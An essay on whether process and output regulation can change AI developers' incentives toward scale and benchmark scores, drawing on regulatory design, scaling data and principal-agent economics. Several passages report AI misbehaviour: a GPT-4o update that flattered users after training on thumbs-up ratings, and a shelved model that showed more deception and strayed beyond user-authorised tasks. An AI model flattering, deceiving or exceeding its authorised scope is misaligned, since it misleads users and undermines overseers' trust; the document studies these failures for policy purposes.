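# Can process and output regulation govern AI whose incentives reward scale and narrow metrics?

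## What are process regulation and output regulation?

Governments mostly regulate artificial intelligence (AI) in one of two ways. Process regulation governs how a developer works, for example by requiring it to assess risks, keep documents, run tests and report accidents. Output regulation governs what a system may produce or how well it must perform, whatever method its developer used. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction between "process" and "substantive" regulation. In its example from food law, requiring a nutrition label is process regulation, while banning an ingredient is substantive regulation.

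Legislatures now produce many such rules. US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The European Union's AI Act, the most comprehensive AI law so far, relies heavily on process regulation, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) treats it as a clear example of that approach.

Critics doubt that either kind of rule affects the incentives that drive developers. An incentive is anything that makes one choice more attractive than another to a firm, a researcher or a funder, such as profit, investment, prestige or the fear of a fine. To judge whether a rule could change an incentive, we need to know exactly what the rule requires and what an official can check. The terms "process" and "output" are a little too coarse to tell us that.

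### Means and ends, steps and results

A finer scheme for classifying rules comes from outside AI. The US pipeline safety regulator asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, how to design rules for industries where accidents are rare but catastrophic. The resulting 2018 report sorts rules along two dimensions, defined in the National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*.

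One way rules differ is in whether they specify means or ends. A means rule requires a firm to take particular actions, such as installing a certain valve, keeping records or training workers. An ends rule requires a result, such as that all of a building's occupants can get out within a set time, and lets the firm choose how to achieve it.

The other dimension is whether the rule addresses one contributor to a problem ("micro") or the problem as a whole ("macro"). American car regulation uses both. To reduce road deaths, regulators issue hundreds of separate standards for lights, brakes, stability and so on. To reduce fuel use, they set an average for a manufacturer's whole fleet and let the company decide how to handle weight, engines and aerodynamics.

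Crossing the two dimensions gives four kinds of rule. The examples in the table are the National Academies' own.

| | Means: what the firm must do | Ends: what the firm must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| A specific step (micro) | Prescriptive rule: install a particular type of valve | Performance standard: keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a limit |
| The overall result (macro) | Management-based rule: set up and run a safety management programme | General liability or general duty: keep the workplace free from recognised hazards |

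Process regulation corresponds to the means column, and output regulation corresponds mostly to performance standards. General liability fits neither term well. It concerns results, but the result is harm to someone, and the law acts only after the harm has happened.

### One chatbot under four rules

A medical case from 2025 illustrates the differences. A 60-year-old man who worried about table salt asked OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, how to remove chloride from his diet. He then spent three months replacing his salt with sodium bromide, a former sedative now used mainly for purposes such as cleaning. He developed bromism, a syndrome caused by long overexposure to bromide, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*. What the chatbot told him is uncertain because his doctors could not verify the exchange, as BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide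 Toxicity* notes. Suppose, though, that a legislature wants to stop chatbots from giving dangerous medical advice.

A prescriptive rule would specify the safeguard. For example, the law might require every chatbot to answer any question about swallowing a chemical with the number of a poison-control line. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum imagine a similar law under which a chatbot must respond to requests about self-harm with details of a crisis hotline. Such rules are easy to check, because an inspector can type in a few of the questions they cover and see whether the number appears. But whoever drafts the rule has to foresee the question, and this man was asking about nutrition, so a safeguard against poisons might well have missed his question.

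A performance standard would set a required result instead. The law might allow a chatbot to give dangerous answers to at most one in a thousand medical questions, and the inspector would check this with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The developer could choose how to meet that limit. The one-in-a-thousand limit is hypothetical, and *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no major AI framework has yet specified "acceptable risk" in measurable terms.

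Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, accept that performance standards might work where a company uses a general-purpose model for one narrow job, such as giving medical advice from patient information. They are much less hopeful when a model does many jobs. A restaurant's ordering system looks harmless until customers ask it about life-threatening allergens, which a test of how well it takes orders would not have covered.

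The legislature cares whether people get hurt, but a benchmark score is only a proxy metric for that. A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that people use in place of a goal that is hard to measure. Software managers use one when they count lines of code because good programming is hard to measure. If they then reward programmers for writing more lines, programmers write long, repetitive code, and the count becomes a worse measure of their work. This is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people gain by improving it. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the programming example and applies the law to the tests that AI oversight relies on. A developer that can't sell its chatbot until it passes the thousand questions has a reason to train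 the model on very similar questions.

Under a management-based rule, the developer would choose both the safeguard and the target, but would have to write, follow and update a plan for finding and reducing risks. Coglianese and Crum would have the plan document what people use the system for, what its goals are and how it could fail or cause harm. The firm then acts on the plan, checks the results and revises the plan, a cycle that management writers call "plan-do-check-act". For medical advice, the plan might include red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers, and a way for users to report bad ones. This approach is attractive because the developer, who knows the system better than any official, does the detailed thinking.

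An inspector under this rule would read the plan and the records to check whether the plan had been followed. The National Academies stress that management-based rules do not require a firm to reach any specific level of safety, so the chatbot's answers are at most evidence of whether the developer complied. A developer could therefore comply fully even if its chatbot's answers put a customer in hospital, and could break the law with a harmless chatbot if it never wrote a plan.

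One worry is paper compliance, which means meeting a rule's documentation requirements without reducing the risk it targets. For example, café staff might initial the fridge-temperature log every hour without opening the fridge. To prevent this, Coglianese and Crum would have government officials, outside firms or both audit the plans and how companies carry them out. An audit is an examination of a developer's claims or systems by someone other than the team that made them.

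Auditors of AI can assess a team's paperwork or the system it builds. The scoring guide in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) scores the two separately. For regulatory compliance, a team gets a high process score if its plan is detailed enough for someone to carry out without further instructions. The outcome score depends on whether the system meets the relevant standards and has a working audit process. A medical chatbot could have a detailed plan but fall short of the standards, and an overall "pass" would hide this.

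Under general liability, the developer would have no obligation in advance except to avoid causing the harm, and would pay if the advice injured someone. There would be no inspections, and a court would examine the injury, the conversation and the link between them afterwards. The bromide case suggests that this can be awkward. The doctors could not verify the conversation, and when Live Science contacted OpenAI, a spokesperson pointed to terms of service under which the product is not for diagnosing or treating any condition. A court would have to decide how much responsibility such terms shift to the user. It might also have to divide the rest among the model's developer, the suppliers of its training data and any company that built a product on it.

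Liability can still change behaviour before harm occurs. The National Academies give the example of wet-floor signs, which the prospect of paying for a fall can lead cleaners to put out even if no rule requires them. Chatbot companies already face the prospect of liability. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) mentions wrongful-death suits in the United States that blame them for the suicides of young people.

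### Mixed laws and misleading labels

Laws rarely fit in one cell of the table. The National Academies found that safety regulators who require management systems tend to add narrower rules for particular sources of risk. The EU AI Act similarly requires continuous risk management for high-risk systems and bans certain uses outright, such as social scoring by governments.

Disclosure rules are harder to classify because they can serve different purposes. A law that makes a developer publish test results so that customers can choose sensibly prescribes one specific step, but the same requirement works more like a management-based rule if its purpose is to make the developer notice its own contribution to a danger. The registration scheme that Hadfield favours is about the least demanding form of process regulation. Developers of the most advanced models would tell the government how large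 a model is, what data went into it, how they tested it and what risks they know of, but they would not have to meet any standard or run any particular test.

The usual labels are needlessly confusing. Some regulators use "performance-based" to mean an emissions limit, and others use it to mean a management plan. "Prescriptive" suggests rigidity, but management-based rules are also prescriptive, since they tell firms how to manage themselves. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) gives "process-oriented", "risk-based" and "enforced self-regulation" as other names for management-based regulation. In The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017), Coglianese and the committee's staff director, Thomas Menzies, complain that regulators have relied on such labels for too long. In AI, too, one person who calls for "performance-based" rules may mean a test score,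 while another means a set of written procedures.

The National Academies' scheme puts emissions taxes and tradable permits in the same cell as ordinary performance standards, because what the firm owes depends on its measured output. Regulating outputs and changing incentives therefore overlap more than the debate over AI tends to assume. The practical difference is that a factory that already meets a fixed limit gains nothing from the rule by polluting less, whereas a factory that pays per tonne saves money on every tonne it cuts.

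### Three positions on incentives

Economists use externalities to explain why a firm's incentives can lead it to do harm. An externality is a harm or benefit of an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it. A household with a wood stove gets the heat, and the neighbours get some of the smoke. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, one anonymous participant describes the race among AI developers as an externality problem in which developers keep the profits while society bears much of the harm, so each developer rushes ahead and spends too little on safety.

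People who accept some version of that diagnosis disagree about the remedy. Some argue that process and output rules cannot correct the incentives. They say that as long as investors and customers reward whoever builds larger systems sooner and scores highest on narrow tests, developers will treat each legal requirement as another target to meet with as little effort as possible. Much of this reasoning comes from the essay in Issues in Science and Technology, although the essay ends with proposals for better oversight.

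Defenders of process regulation reply that a well-enforced process rule is itself an incentive. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that if courts and the public can examine a developer's safety documents, companies have a reason to compete on how well they manage risk. This depends heavily on enforcement, and Coglianese and Crum say that regulators will need money, skilled staff and constant attention.

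Others would change incentives directly, through liability, taxes, research funding and public purchasing. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) summarises the economist Daron Acemoglu's programme, which would even out taxes on labour and capital and steer subsidies and prestige away from work that merely optimises prediction benchmarks. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) favours mechanisms that put a price on AI risk. Few of these proponents want to abolish rules. Project Syndicate's *Governments Must Shape AI's Future* calls regulation necessary but insufficient, and *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) argues that governments should shape the conditions of AI investment as well as enforce formal requirements.

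## What do the incentives in AI development reward?

The incentives in AI development mostly favour larger systems and high scores on narrow tests, as critics assume when they say that rules leave those incentives untouched. But the rewards go to capable models, and developers have moved away from size when another method brought greater rewards. Some incentives also favour caution, and the best recent example is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve a model.

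### The money going into scale

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft account for much of the spending on AI infrastructure. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that they spent over $210 billion on capital projects such as data centres and their chips in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. That quarter's total equalled 84% of their capital spending for all of 2024. The companies also raised their full-year spending plans during the year.

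| Company | Planned 2026 spending, as of January | As of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | at least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | at least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

*AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts total expected spending at nearly three times the level of two years ago. Microsoft cut its spending plan by $5 billion after July, but only because other firms were late in delivering capacity.

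Forecasters expect the growth to continue. The analyst firm TrendForce, which adds Oracle and four Chinese companies to the list, predicts capital spending of $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Much of this spending is a bet on future income. The Chinese outlet Jiemian News (界面新闻, 2026) reports that the rating agency S&P Global expects the six largest American spenders to pay out more on operations and investment than they take in (negative free operating cash flow) in both years, and does not expect a recovery until 2029.

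These sums overstate what companies spend on training, because the same data centres run finished models for customers and Amazon's capital budget also covers warehouses. Compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, measures a training run more directly. Researchers often count it in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. In *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (2024), written for the research institute Epoch AI, Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán estimated that the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, or 16- to 25-fold every two years. It is hard to tell whether that pace has held since then, because the leading developers now publish very little about the compute they use.

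### Why developers expect size to pay

A chatbot is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that loss falls smoothly with more compute, more data and more parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model.

The curve is a power law. When data and model size grow in step with compute, C, the loss is roughly proportional to C^−0.05. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89.

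Each further 11% improvement requires ten times as much computation, but the improvement is unusually predictable. An AI developer can train a few small models, plot the curve and show investors roughly how well a large one should perform. A drug company can't predict in this way what a tenfold larger research budget will yield. CoRecursive, a podcast about software, discusses Kaplan's curves under the heading "Why Throwing GPUs at It Just Worked" (GPUs are the chips that do most of the training).

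*Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, 2024) describes another reason for cloud companies to back large models. Three of these companies supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion that young AI firms raised in 2023. The firms then spent most of their capital on cloud computing, up to 80–90% of it in early funding rounds. A cloud company can thus recover a good part of its investment as sales even if the firm it backed never makes a profit, and it recovers more if that firm trains bigger models.

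### The "bigger-is-better" critique

The cloud deals are one part of a wider argument that Varoquaux and colleagues made in 2024. They accept that scale is useful in some cases, but reject the assumptions that scale is what drives improvement and that every interesting problem needs a large model.

Their evidence comes largely from specialised tasks. They plot performance against size or training time for six kinds of work, including outlining organs in medical scans and detecting objects in photographs, and find that the gains tend to level off. A model of about one gigabyte does well on the scans. On the sort of tables businesses keep, methods built from decision trees predict better than neural networks and run much faster. In one study predicting seizures after surgery in epilepsy patients, logistic regression, a simple statistical method, did as well as deep learning. They also point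 out that performance varies as much among models of similar size as it does between large and small ones.

Varoquaux and colleagues argue that researchers keep using large models, even though small ones often suffice, because their profession rewards it. A handful of benchmarks define the state of the art, and beating them helps researchers win prizes, tenure and funding. Larger models have tended to beat smaller ones on those benchmarks. Peer reviewers add to the pressure. One wondered whether the problem a paper addressed would disappear with a bigger model and more data, and asked for a demonstration. University labs can rarely afford such experiments, so they turn to industry for computing and become dependent on the companies whose approach they might otherwise question.

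The critique also covers energy use, privacy, the concentration of power in a few companies, and finances. Varoquaux and colleagues doubted that large models made economic sense, citing an estimated loss of $5 billion at OpenAI in 2024. That doubt is still reasonable, because spending has roughly tripled since then and, if S&P is right, will exceed income for some time.

Varoquaux and colleagues address their recommendations to other researchers rather than legislators. They want conferences to value work on small systems and on questions such as how to quantify a model's uncertainty. They also want every study of a large system to compare it with a simpler one, and every paper to report the compute, energy and memory it used. Reviewers, in their view, should stop asking for experiments more expensive than those already in the paper. They would also redefine the state of the art as a frontier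 made up of the best performance available at each level of computing resources. Matching an existing result with a tenth of the compute would then count as an advance, just as setting a new record does.

### What pretraining has delivered since

The argument appeared just as many people were starting to think that pretraining had stopped producing much improvement. Results from 2026 are strong evidence against that view. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki acknowledged that the record would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

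The figures are log-perplexities, another name for this kind of loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The log-perplexity is the average of this loss over every token in the test text. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69.

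overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, which means that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37% and GPT-4 about 40%. A later model reached about 0.76, or 47%, and began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%. These small improvements in prediction accompanied very large differences in what the models could do.

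METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, then analysed the record, which covers 13 models that OpenAI tested on a fixed set of its own code kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

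There are several reasons to be cautious about the kink. OpenAI has said the test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, although the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reports this in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), doubts that explanation. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for that. Two broad indices of capability do not show the same break. The Swedish news site Techkoll (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this is because models differ in how well they use extra output.

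*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this reading, the line is steep because OpenAI is catching up, and it should flatten again when the backlog runs out.

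Even so, catching up is possible only if there were gains left to make. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in December, showing that its loss has been falling too. Predictions that pretraining would soon stop yielding better models were wrong.

It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to size. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods. A small experiment suggests that methods matter a good deal. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of published model designs and public training datasets, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as compute-efficient, while better model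 designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Patel and Han used far less compute than a leading developer would and judged the models on fairly easy tests, so the ratio might well be different at the frontier. But the result supports the claim of Varoquaux and colleagues that progress depends on much more than scale.

OpenAI's record also suggests that developers care about more than size. Pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from what happens after pretraining. Much of that was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Epoch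 AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the same pattern more widely. Models that reason step by step before answering brought a sudden jump in performance, and since then they have improved two to three times as fast as other models.

Reinforcement learning also uses plenty of compute, so developers had partly just moved their spending to where it added the most capability. A developer that found a cheaper route to a better model would have every reason to take it, even though investors may talk about the size of a data centre. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree to limit pretraining loss. According to Lorica, Anthropic warns that such a limit would similarly encourage them to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, despite its safety problems.

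### Does scale crowd out other research?

One can accept all of this and still think the field puts too much into scale. Varoquaux and colleagues argue that large models draw researchers away from problems in health, education and climate where a small, well-chosen model would do more good. Falling loss at OpenAI is not evidence against their argument, because a hospital that needs to predict seizures gains little from a model that is better at predicting OpenAI's code if logistic regression already predicts seizures well enough.

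Crowding out is harder to demonstrate than diminishing returns, because it concerns research that nobody did. Varoquaux and colleagues cite work by Tamay Besiroglu and others, who found that academic-only teams became less common in compute-intensive research as the gap in computing resources widened. That finding doesn't show that health or climate research shrank as a result. The field was also growing fast. The share of new American computer science PhDs who specialised in AI rose from 10.2% in 2010 to 19.1% in 2021, so small-model research could have gained people even as its share of the field fell.

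Large-scale AI work probably crowds out other research more by taking attention than by taking money. If Meta had not spent billions on data centres, it would be unlikely to have given the money to epilepsy researchers. Reviewers' time, conference places and PhD students' ambitions are scarcer, and a reviewer who asks for a bigger model can do real damage there.

The evidence is better on what the research community says it values. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri, Card and colleagues (2022) studied 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, half from 2008–09 and half from 2018–19. They read the papers line by line and recorded each quality that the writers presented as a merit of their work, finding 59 in all. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers. Only 15% explained how the project met a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harm.

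Efficiency was also among the most common merits. Birhane and colleagues found that writers usually praised it for letting them scale up, and seldom for saving resources. They also found that the share of papers with at least one author from a company rose from 24% in the earlier group to 55% in the later one.

The study has limits. Researchers may care about social benefit without mentioning it in a technical paper, and the sample ends before 2020, when NeurIPS, one of the two conferences, began asking authors for a broader impact statement. Still, younger researchers imitate highly cited papers, and a student who read these hundred would learn to succeed by improving a metric.

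### What happens when the number is the prize

Companies have learned a similar lesson, with more money at stake. Chatbot Arena is a public website where a visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a ranking, which developers quote in their announcements. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers.

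Singh and colleagues found that a few large developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. This practice raises the published score even if every version is equally good, because each score is partly luck and the developer picks the luckiest. With 27 equally good versions and normally distributed errors, the highest score should be about two standard deviations above the model's true level. In their own small test, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, and the scores differed by 17 points.

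Access to the Arena's data gave large developers a further advantage. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI each received around a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with openly available weights (the trained parameters) shared about 30%. To measure the effect of this data, the researchers trained a model on mixtures containing different amounts of it. On a test resembling the Arena, the model won 23.5% of its contests when trained without Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture, but it did no better on a general test of knowledge. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis and replied that any developer was free to submit as many versions as it liked. Letting every developer do this may make the contest fairer, but it doesn't make the winning score more accurate.

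Selective reporting makes a model look better than it is, but training on a flawed measure can make the model itself worse. This happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

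*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how a model became sycophantic. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI thought the new reward had weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. User ratings were a proxy for helpfulness, and training the model to improve them made them a less reliable measure of it, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

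The decision to release the update reveals even more about these incentives than its training does. The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery, so it had only this vague unease to weigh against several good results, and it released the update. It later called this the wrong decision. This could happen without anyone there being reckless. Scoring rules can do similar harm when they reward a model for guessing instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

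### Incentives that favour caution

The flattering model lasted only a few days because users noticed and complained in public. Concern for its reputation can therefore lead a developer to fix a fault quite fast, provided that ordinary users can see the fault. Users can easily share a screenshot of a chatbot calling a terrible business plan brilliant, but most users of a model that would help a skilled attacker break into a power company would never see it do so.

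Business customers apply steadier pressure. Varoquaux and colleagues cite the travel company Booking.com, which found that beyond a certain point, better model performance stopped adding value, and efficiency and robustness mattered more. Buyers also have reason to distrust headline scores. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of the length of task AI can handle, measured by the time a person would need, with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam partly derived the estimates from a general capability index, so the conversion may account for some of the gap. Even a much smaller gap would matter to a company planning to hand its accounts to an AI agent.

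Fear of liability, including the wrongful-death suits that chatbot companies already face, pushes in the same direction.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that these pressures can sometimes outweigh the hurry to release. On 28 September, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company would not launch the model in October 2026 as planned. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and difficulty staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI (2026) has since said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

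In April 2025 OpenAI released a model despite its testers' misgivings, but in September 2026 it abandoned a planned launch because of poor test results. The second decision is a counterexample to the idea that developers treat every safety check as a formality. However, OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results itself. It also lost little by abandoning the launch, since it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

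A model that deceives its users and goes beyond its assigned task is a bad product, so OpenAI's customers wanted roughly what its safety team wanted. Commercial pressure gives a developer much less reason to hold back a model that serves its customers well but endangers other people.

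## Why might rules fail to correct those incentives?

When the market gives a developer no reason to protect outsiders, a legislature can try to create one by requiring safety work. But officials can enforce only what they can check, and much of the most valuable safety work is hard to check. Economists explained why this matters decades ago, in research on how employers should pay workers.

### Rewarding what an employer can measure

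*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores, as some reformers wanted. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they thought teachers paid by scores would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In 1989, one teacher in South Carolina went beyond drilling and gave her geography classes the answers to a statewide test.

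In the simplest version of the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks. How tiring the work is depends only on the total effort, and each extra hour is more tiring than the last. The employer values both tasks but can measure only one, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured performance.

When two tasks are equally tiring but only one is measured and earns a bonus, the worker puts all their effort into the measured task, however small the bonus. With no bonus, the worker has no reason to prefer either task. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will willingly do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage, so the employer can ask for a sensible split. The best bonus is therefore zero if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task.

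They use this result to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and disruptive. Homeowners can tell when a job is late but can't easily measure a builder's attention to detail. Commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, and their contracts often do reward punctuality.

An AI developer is roughly like a builder who gets a huge bonus for finishing early. Everyone can see a model's release date and benchmark scores, but few people outside the company can tell how hard its staff looked for dangerous behaviour.

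Suppose a developer divides its staff's time among making a model more capable, finding and fixing dangers, and preparing the documents that a regulator requires. In this invented example, an hour of capability work earns the company €1,000. An hour of paperwork saves €1,500 in expected fines until the file is complete, and nothing after that. An hour of finding and fixing dangers earns €400, because it prevents some embarrassing failures. The company will complete the file and then spend every remaining hour on capability.

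Doubling the fine for an incomplete file would change nothing, since the company already completes it. Requiring a longer file would slow the company a little by taking hours from capability work, but none of those hours would go to safety. Paper compliance can therefore arise without anyone lying. In practice, the first hours of safety work are usually worth more than later ones, so a real company would do some safety work and stop when the next hour of capability work would be worth more to it.

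### When the same theory favours rules

The result depends on the two tasks competing for effort, and sometimes they don't. In the more general version of the model, the best bonus for the measured task depends on this expression:

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more work on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. C₁₂ is how much harder a further hour on one task becomes as the worker does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. When the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive, so the bonus should be smaller and may need to be negative. When work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative, so a larger bonus is worthwhile.

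A legislature should therefore ask which required documents make real safety work easier. If a law requires a developer to report how its model performs on tests for dangerous capabilities, the staff have to build those tests and can then use them to find faults. Writing a twenty-page statement of the company's commitment to safety doesn't help them do that.

An employer can also encourage an unmeasured task by making the alternatives less attractive. Many offices ban personal phone calls because a ban is easier to enforce than a limit of 2% of working hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that such restrictions should be tightest where performance is hardest to measure. They describe the rigid rules of bureaucracies as "an optimal response to difficulties in measuring and rewarding performance".

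The multitask model is a good argument against rewarding a narrow measure of safety, but it also supports flat restrictions when nobody can measure safety well, so it doesn't work well as an argument against regulation in general. For example, a law might forbid a developer to release an AI model until outside testers have had it for two months. An inspector could check the dates, and the developer could no longer release it two months sooner by skipping its own safety work.

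An employer can abolish a bonus that causes concern, but a regulator can't order customers and investors to stop rewarding fast releases. A government can only offset that reward with penalties or taxes, or restrict what a developer may do to earn it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting jobs, so that one worker does the hard-to-measure tasks for a nearly fixed wage and another does the measurable tasks with strong incentives. A developer can partly copy this by giving its safety staff no bonus for releases. But the arrangement works only if the tasks can be separated, and Holmstrom and Milgrom doubt that a production worker's speed can be separated from attention to detail. The decision to release a model similarly combines speed and care, and the executives who make it usually benefit from an early release.

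### When a penalty is large enough

The size of a penalty matters as much as what it punishes. Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion a year could earn an extra €2 billion by skipping legally required safety tests and releasing a model three months early. If the fine is 3% of turnover and the company thinks it has a 20% chance of being caught, it would expect to lose €120 million in fines on average, far less than it would gain.

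| Consequence of being caught | Cost | Chance | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 3% of turnover | €600 million | 20% | €120 million |
| Lost sales when the regulator removes the model from the market | €10 billion | 20% | €2 billion |
| Both | €10.6 billion | 20% | €2.12 billion |

The fine alone does not deter the company. Even if detection were certain, the company would pay €600 million and keep €1.4 billion. With a 20% chance of detection, a fine would have to reach €10 billion, half the company's turnover, to cancel the gain.

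The threat of removal from the market changes the decision, because the expected cost now exceeds the €2 billion gain, but only by €120 million. If the chance of detection fell below about 19%, rushing would be profitable again. The calculation also counts all €10 billion in lost sales as lost profit. That is roughly right if the company has already paid for its data centres and can't use them for anything else, but too high if it saves a lot by serving fewer customers.

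The company can also influence its chance of being caught. Suppose spending €50 million on immaculate documents would cut that chance from 20% to 5%. The expected penalty would fall to €530 million, and rushing would be very profitable. A harsher penalty makes both compliance and concealment more valuable, so a legislature that raises fines without improving inspection may mostly improve companies' documents.

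Officials must also be willing to use their powers. If the company sees only a one-in-four chance that a government would withdraw a model that hospitals and banks rely on, the €2 billion in the table falls to €500 million. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared METR's monitoring of his company to bank supervision. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government backs them with serious penalties.

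### Two firms in a race

So far, the company in this example has had no competitors. Competition makes the problem worse because a careful firm loses customers to a fast one. A game with invented payoffs illustrates this. Each firm chooses to be careful or fast, and the first number in each cell is Firm A's profit.

| | Firm B is careful | Firm B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A is careful | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
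| Firm A is fast | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B is careful, A earns 8 by being fast and 6 by being careful. If B is fast, A earns 3 by being fast and 1 by being careful. A therefore does better by being fast whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both end up fast and earn 3 each, although each would have earned 6 if both had been careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

An expected penalty for being fast can change both firms' choices. Being fast earns a firm 2 more whatever its rival does (8 rather than 6, or 3 rather than 1), so any expected penalty above 2 makes being careful the better choice. With an expected penalty of 2.5, for example, a fast firm would earn 5.5 against a careful rival and 0.5 against a fast one. Both firms then choose to be careful, neither pays the penalty, and each earns twice as much as it did in the race. A company could therefore sincerely want a strict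 law that also covers its rival.

If the penalty is 1, both firms stay fast and pay it. Each gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get without a penalty, and the public gets no extra safety.

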